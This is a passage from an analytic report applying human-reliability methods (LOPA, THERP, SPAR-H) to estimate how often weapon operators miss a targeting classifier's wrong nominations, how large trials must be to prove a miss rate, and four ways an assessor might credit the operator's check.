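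Bridges and Clark suggest that each operator practise each alarm response about once a year if the company relies on its own drills for evidence. They assume that an operator who practises less often than needed is certain to fail, and they estimate that fatigue can multiply error rates by up to 20. A targeting unit could practise with planted wrong nominations, and would need new examples whenever an update changed the kinds of mistake its classifier makes.

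A procedural requirement fails most clearly at validation. Bridges and Clark report that some organisations claim the 0.1 figure because they have a written procedure and a training programme. They reject that claim and prefer to test the operators. At three chemical plants, a tester handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing an alarm and timed the response. The drill tested whether operators knew what to do, but not whether they would have noticed the alarm.

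That omission would invalidate a test of weapon confirmation. An operator who reads on a card that a nomination is wrong will reject it. Noticing the error is the hard part, so testers have to hide wrong nominations among valid ones.

An operator who approves labelled video within seconds fails the independence condition and probably the capability condition. An operator who sees the unlabelled image first, has a second source and enough time, and takes part in regular hidden tests could plausibly meet all four conditions.

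### THERP and the person who checks another's work

LOPA treats a safeguard as either independent or not, whereas the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) allows for degrees of dependence. Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out THERP in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, a draft for interim use written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Boring and Gertman (2016) told NRC trainees in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course* that THERP was still the basis for most work on dependence between human errors.

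In THERP, an analyst multiplies the probability of an error by the probability that the checker misses it, just as e times m gives the share of nominations that end in a wrong approval. Swain and Guttmann estimate how often checkers miss errors:

| Type of check | Probability that the checker misses an error |
|---|---|
| Routine check with a checklist or written procedure | 0.10 |
| Routine check without written material | 0.20 |
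| Special, one-off check, such as a supervisor watching a novice | 0.05 |
| Hands-on check that involves taking measurements | 0.01 |

These estimates are uncertain. For the routine check with a checklist, Swain and Guttmann give a range of 0.05 to 0.5. They had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants, so they extrapolated from studies of factory inspectors and from their own experience in weapons production. The inspectors found between 30 and 90 per cent of defects. They did worst when defects were rare, when they only watched, and when they had to look for several kinds at once.

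The values also assume that the checker can see the state of the equipment without interpreting anything. That may be true of a valve position, but a targeting operator looking at a blurred vehicle has to interpret the image. THERP's figures are therefore more likely to overstate the operator's reliability than to understate it.

#### When the first error makes the second more likely

Swain and Guttmann observe that a checker who trusts a colleague's work often fails to "see" an error in plain view. To allow for such effects, they raise the probability of the second failure when the first has occurred. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, give the equations from the final 1983 edition. In the table, k is the probability that the checker would miss an error if the two people's mistakes were unrelated. Each equation raises the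 miss rate from k part of the way towards 1.

| Dependence | Equation for m | m if k = 0.10 | Wrong approvals per 1,000 nominations if e = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.10 | 10 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 0.145 | about 15 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 0.23 | 23 |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 0.55 | 55 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100 |

The analyst must judge which level of dependence applies. Swain and Guttmann illustrate the choice with a tax return. Someone who checks a sum by adding the column again in the same direction is likely to repeat a mistake. Adding it in the opposite direction makes the dependence low. If a customer gives an accountant false but believable records, dependence is complete because the accountant cannot detect the problem. When in doubt between two levels, the analyst should choose the higher.

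Checking the classifier's label against the video the classifier has just analysed is like adding the column again in the same direction, so high dependence seems reasonable. With k = 0.10, m is (1 + 0.10) / 2, or 0.55, and operators approve 55 wrong nominations in every 1,000. If operators consult a radar image before seeing the label, an analyst might argue for low dependence, which lowers the number of wrong approvals to about 15. An operator who can compare the nomination only with the database that produced it is in the accountant's position.

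The analyst's choice of level can decide whether a system passes. In the earlier example with a 2 per cent ceiling on wrong engagements, m could be no higher than about 0.17, so the system would pass with a level of "low" but fail with "moderate".

#### The figure of 1 in 1,000

Smith's fault trees for weapon software use an operator error rate of 0.001. With the same classifier, that rate would mean one wrong approval in 10,000 nominations. THERP's estimate is 100 times higher with zero dependence and 550 times higher with high dependence. Even if an analyst accepts 0.001 as the value of k, low dependence between the errors raises m to (1 + 0.019) / 20, or about 0.05.

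Nuclear work does use a figure of 0.001, but for simpler tasks. In a table that Bridges and Clark reproduce from the handbook, it is the probability that someone using a short checklist correctly will skip an item. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, present a later, simpler method called SPAR-H. Its starting error probabilities under normal conditions are 0.001 for carrying out an action and 0.01 for making a diagnosis. Deciding whether a vehicle is a launcher is closer to a diagnosis than to an action such as pressing the correct key. If the operator has barely enough time, SPAR-H multiplies the diagnosis figure by ten, and high stress doubles the result to 0.2.

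Results from simulators also suggest that 0.001 is optimistic. In examinations covered by an NRC report, nuclear plant operators failed 45 of 4,071 critical tasks, or 1.1 per cent. That is 11 times the failure rate of Smith's operator, even though the plant operators were trained and knew they were being examined. The report draws no conclusion about performance in real accidents, and the tasks differ from recognising targets.

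THERP is more useful for spotting an implausible claim than for supplying a value for m. Yang and Park point out that the weights in its equations have no documented technical basis, though engineers have used them unchanged for over four decades. In a preliminary analysis of student operators on a reactor simulator, they estimated the dependence between eight pairs of actions at about 20 to 100 per cent, whereas THERP's low, moderate and high levels correspond to 5, 14 and 50 per cent. Their estimates may be too high, because each rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed, and the published table includes no pair without a joint failure. The NRC has also acknowledged that different methods of estimating human error often produce different results.

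#### Adding more checkers

A programme might try to lower m by requiring a second approval. Swain and Guttmann would assume that the second checker misses half of the errors the first one missed, and would give no credit for a third checker. If one operator misses 20 per cent of wrong nominations, two together would miss about 10 per cent. If their errors were independent, they would miss 4 per cent. In an experiment Swain and Guttmann cite, experienced electronics inspectors found 45 per cent of defects in the first inspection and about 15 per cent more in each of the next two. After the sixth inspection they found almost nothing new.

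Swain and Guttmann also describe a check that no longer worked. An inspector at an assembly plant was supposed to look up how tightly a part should be fastened, then watch the meter on the assembler's wrench. Instead, the inspector asked the assembler for the correct value. The assembler then tightened the part while looking at the inspector rather than the meter, until the inspector said it was fine. An analyst who assumed the inspector caught the usual 90 per cent of errors would have understated the risk tenfold. An operator who reads the label "launcher" and then glances at the picture may be doing much the same thing.

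### Where the comparison with plants breaks down

An enemy may disguise vehicles or build decoys to fool both the classifier and the operator, so a miss rate that was accurate before a war can become wrong during it. Suppose 1,000 nominations include 100 ordinary errors, of which operators miss 10. The enemy then disguises 100 trucks as launchers, and the classifier nominates them all. If operators miss 80 of those, wrong approvals rise from 10 to 90 and the miss rate, m, rises from 0.10 to 0.45. Plant methods have no standard allowance for deliberate deception. Boring and Gertman's definition of human error excludes even malevolent behaviour by the staff.

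Another difference is that a plant alarm alerts the operator to a problem, whereas a classifier that mislabels a drilling truck triggers no alarm and gives the operator a reason to approve the attack. Confirmation is therefore more like the inspections in THERP than the alarm responses that are assigned a failure probability of 0.1 in LOPA.

Plants usually have other safeguards if the operator fails. In one of Bridges' examples, an operator watches the level in the storage tanks, but the tanks also have automatic valves, an overflow line to other tanks and walls strong enough for the highest pressure the feed can produce. In a weapon that fires on approval, the operator may be the last safeguard. Plant staff also find out when a tank overflows, but a military unit may never learn what it hit, so a bad estimate of m is much harder to correct from experience.

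Swain and Guttmann reject the idea that expecting a check makes people so careless that a plant would be safer without it. They knew of no such case in the work they studied. This counts against some worries about social shirking, but it doesn't support deliberately weakening a classifier because the programme has an operator.

A human check is in some ways easier to credit in a weapon than in an industrial plant. A weapon that needs approval won't fire if its operator freezes, whereas a plant operator who freezes may let an accident happen. Testers can also show a weapon operator hundreds of recorded nominations without endangering anyone, so good evidence is easier to collect than in many plants.

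### What proof costs

Suppose operators really miss one wrong nomination in ten. The probability that they catch all of the first n is 0.9 to the power of n, which falls just below 5 per cent when n reaches 29. If they catch all 29 wrong nominations in a trial, testers can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that m is at most 0.1. For any other limit, the number of wrong nominations needed is:

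n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − m), rounded up

The number grows roughly tenfold each time the claimed miss rate falls tenfold. The last two columns assume that one nomination in ten is wrong and that operators spend a minute on each nomination.

| Claimed limit on m | Wrong nominations needed, with no misses | All nominations shown | Operator time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 290 | about 5 hours |
| 0.01 | 299 | 2,990 | about 50 hours |
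| 0.001 | 2,995 | 29,950 | about 500 hours |

Even 500 hours is feasible for a major weapon programme. Getting through the trial without a miss is harder. If operators miss 31 per cent of errors, as the earlier rough estimate suggests for West Point cadets, their chance of catching 29 in a row is about 1 in 47,000. Operators who miss only 5 per cent, and so deserve to pass, would still catch all 29 less than a quarter of the time. A programme can allow for one miss by planning a trial with 46 wrong nominations instead of 29, which would still support a limit of 0.1.

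Making half of the nominations wrong would shorten the test, but operators would then probably stay more alert than they do in the field, where errors are rarer. A realistic mix gives a more believable result but takes longer. If only one nomination in 50 is wrong, showing that m is at most 0.01 takes almost 15,000 nominations.

#### Many trials on a few people

The calculation assumes independent trials. A hundred tests of one operator show a lot about that person but much less about the others who will use the weapon.

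Suppose one operator in ten approves everything and the other nine never make a mistake. Across the whole force, m is 0.1. If testers choose three operators at random and show each one 100 wrong nominations, there is a 73 per cent chance that all three are careful operators. The testers would then record 300 catches and no misses, and might report that m is below 0.01. Testing 300 different operators once each would almost certainly produce misses.

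Real operators differ less sharply, but the effect remains. Statisticians often estimate the equivalent number of independent trials by dividing the total by 1 + (t − 1)ρ, where t is the number of trials per person and ρ measures how alike one person's results are. If ten operators each complete 30 trials and ρ is 0.1, their 300 trials provide about as much information as 77 independent ones. With no misses, they support a limit of about 0.04, rather than the 0.01 that 300 independent trials would support. Repeating the same scenes causes a similar loss, since 300 pictures of one truck mainly test whether people recognise that truck.

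Chemical plants have this problem too. Bridges and Clark describe a site with 20 operators and 130 alarm responses. Testing every operator on every response once a year takes 2,600 drills and about 430 staff hours, or 1 per cent of the operators' working time. That gives each response only 20 trials a year, and even 20 trials without a failure show only that the failure probability is below about 0.14. To support a claim of 0.1, the site has to pool results from similar alarms or from several years. A weapon programme could pool results from similar scenes in the same way, but pooling open desert scenes with crowded streets would hide the differences that matter most.

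### Four ways to grant the credit

An assessor can refuse the credit, cap it, base it on measurement, or make it conditional. The choice strongly affects how accurate the classifier has to be. The table uses the wrong-engagement formula with a 2 per cent ceiling and assumes that operators reject 5 per cent of valid nominations.

| Option | Value of m in the assessment | Highest acceptable wrong-nomination rate |
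|---|---|---|
| No credit | None, as if the weapon fired alone | 2% |
| Credit capped at m = 0.5 | 0.5 | about 4% |
| Credit capped at m = 0.1 | 0.1 | about 16% |
| Measured credit, 5 misses in 50 independent trials | 0.20 | about 9% |
| Measured credit, 10 misses in 100 independent trials | 0.16 | about 11% |
| Conditional credit | The measured value, until conditions change | As measured, then 2% |

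#### No credit

If the classifier must pass the assessment without credit for the operator, the result can't depend on an overestimate of the operator, and any errors the operator catches make the weapon more accurate than assessed. Bridges and Clark describe chemical companies that refuse to credit operators, though they don't name them. Applying that practice to weapons is an inference from safety engineering. Wolf would instead count the errors that operators catch.

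The rule requires a stricter classifier, which misses more launchers. It can also lead to more civilian deaths. Suppose analysts who search video unaided choose a wrong target in 8 per cent of their attacks. A new classifier has a wrong-nomination rate of 10 per cent, but its operators reliably catch seven errors in ten, so only about 3 per cent of attacks go wrong. An authority that sets a 5 per cent ceiling and gives no credit for the operators' checks will reject the new system and leave the worse practice in place. The result is 80 wrong engagements per 1,000 attacks instead of about 32.

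The number of attacks matters too. If forces carry out 3,000 attacks with the new system instead of 1,000, they will hit about 97 wrong targets, more than under the old practice.

#### A capped credit

A cap lets an assessor give some credit without accepting an extreme claim. Bridges and Clark support a limit of 0.1 for ordinary LOPA, and Boring and Gertman describe a simplified version of THERP that uses the same value for failing to correct an error. Both sources concern industrial plants, so applying a cap to weapons is again an inference.

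A cap is easy to apply and would have ruled out the figure of 1 in 1,000, but programmes may start to claim the maximum by default. Copying the plants' 0.1 would be generous, given how the cadets and radiologists performed. A limit of 0.5, close to THERP's value for high dependence, would suit an operator who sees only labelled video. It would still be too generous for operators who miss 60 per cent of errors, and it would give a programme with excellent operators no reason to prove how good they are.

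#### A measured credit

With this option, the assessor uses the highest miss rate that is still consistent with the trial at 95 per cent confidence. Operators who miss 5 of 50 wrong nominations and operators who miss 10 of 100 both have an observed rate of 10 per cent, but the upper limits are about 0.20 and 0.16. If e is 0.10, the system passes only if m is no more than about 0.17, so it fails after the smaller trial and passes after the larger one. A programme that wants more credit has to collect more evidence or improve its operators' performance.

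Ben Green's proposal for government algorithms is the closest to this, because it would require evidence that people can oversee an algorithm before an agency relies on their oversight. Bridges and Clark likewise prefer direct tests of operators to expert judgement. Neither source proposes the upper confidence limit for weapons. The limit follows from the ordinary statistical practice of not giving too much credit to a good result that may be due to luck in a small sample.

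The main costs are the trials and the people to run them. Testers need scenes whose true contents they know, including difficult ones, and enough operators to represent the force. They also need to keep the test images secret, or operators will learn the answers. The confidence limit accounts only for chance variation in the sample, not for a trial that was too easy or an enemy who invents a new disguise.

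#### A credit that lapses

An assessor can tie a measured credit to the conditions of the trial, such as a minute per nomination, a particular camera, a second source and recent training. If a unit changes one of these, the credit ends until testers measure m again. This is sensible because, in Kelly and Boring's SPAR-H worksheets, a wrong diagnosis is ten times as likely when time is barely adequate and 50 times as likely when a display is misleading, and failure is certain when time is inadequate. A newer NRC model also covers how one failure changes the circumstances in which people act next.

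This option has the most support from named authors, though none proposes all of it for weapons. Lawand advises legal reviewers to attach conditions to their approval, and Bridges wants companies to keep testing their operators and to audit the results, typically after one year and then every five. Ending the accuracy credit automatically when the pace, sensor or training changes is an inference from those practices. A five-year interval would be far too long for a classifier that gets a new version every few months.

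A conditional credit needs constant monitoring. Someone has to log the time spent on each nomination and notice when a software update changes the screen. Units would probably also need to plant wrong nominations during normal work, since a log of times can't show whether operators are still catching errors. The software would have to make it impossible for an approved test nomination to release a weapon.

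The credit may also lapse during an attack, when a commander might need to cut the checking time from a minute to ten seconds. The system would then no longer meet its accuracy requirement. The programme can prepare by testing a stricter classifier setting that meets the requirement without the operator's check. When the credit lapses, the unit switches to that setting, receives fewer nominations and misses some real targets. Without this fallback, the commander must either stop using the system or rely on a credit that no longer applies.
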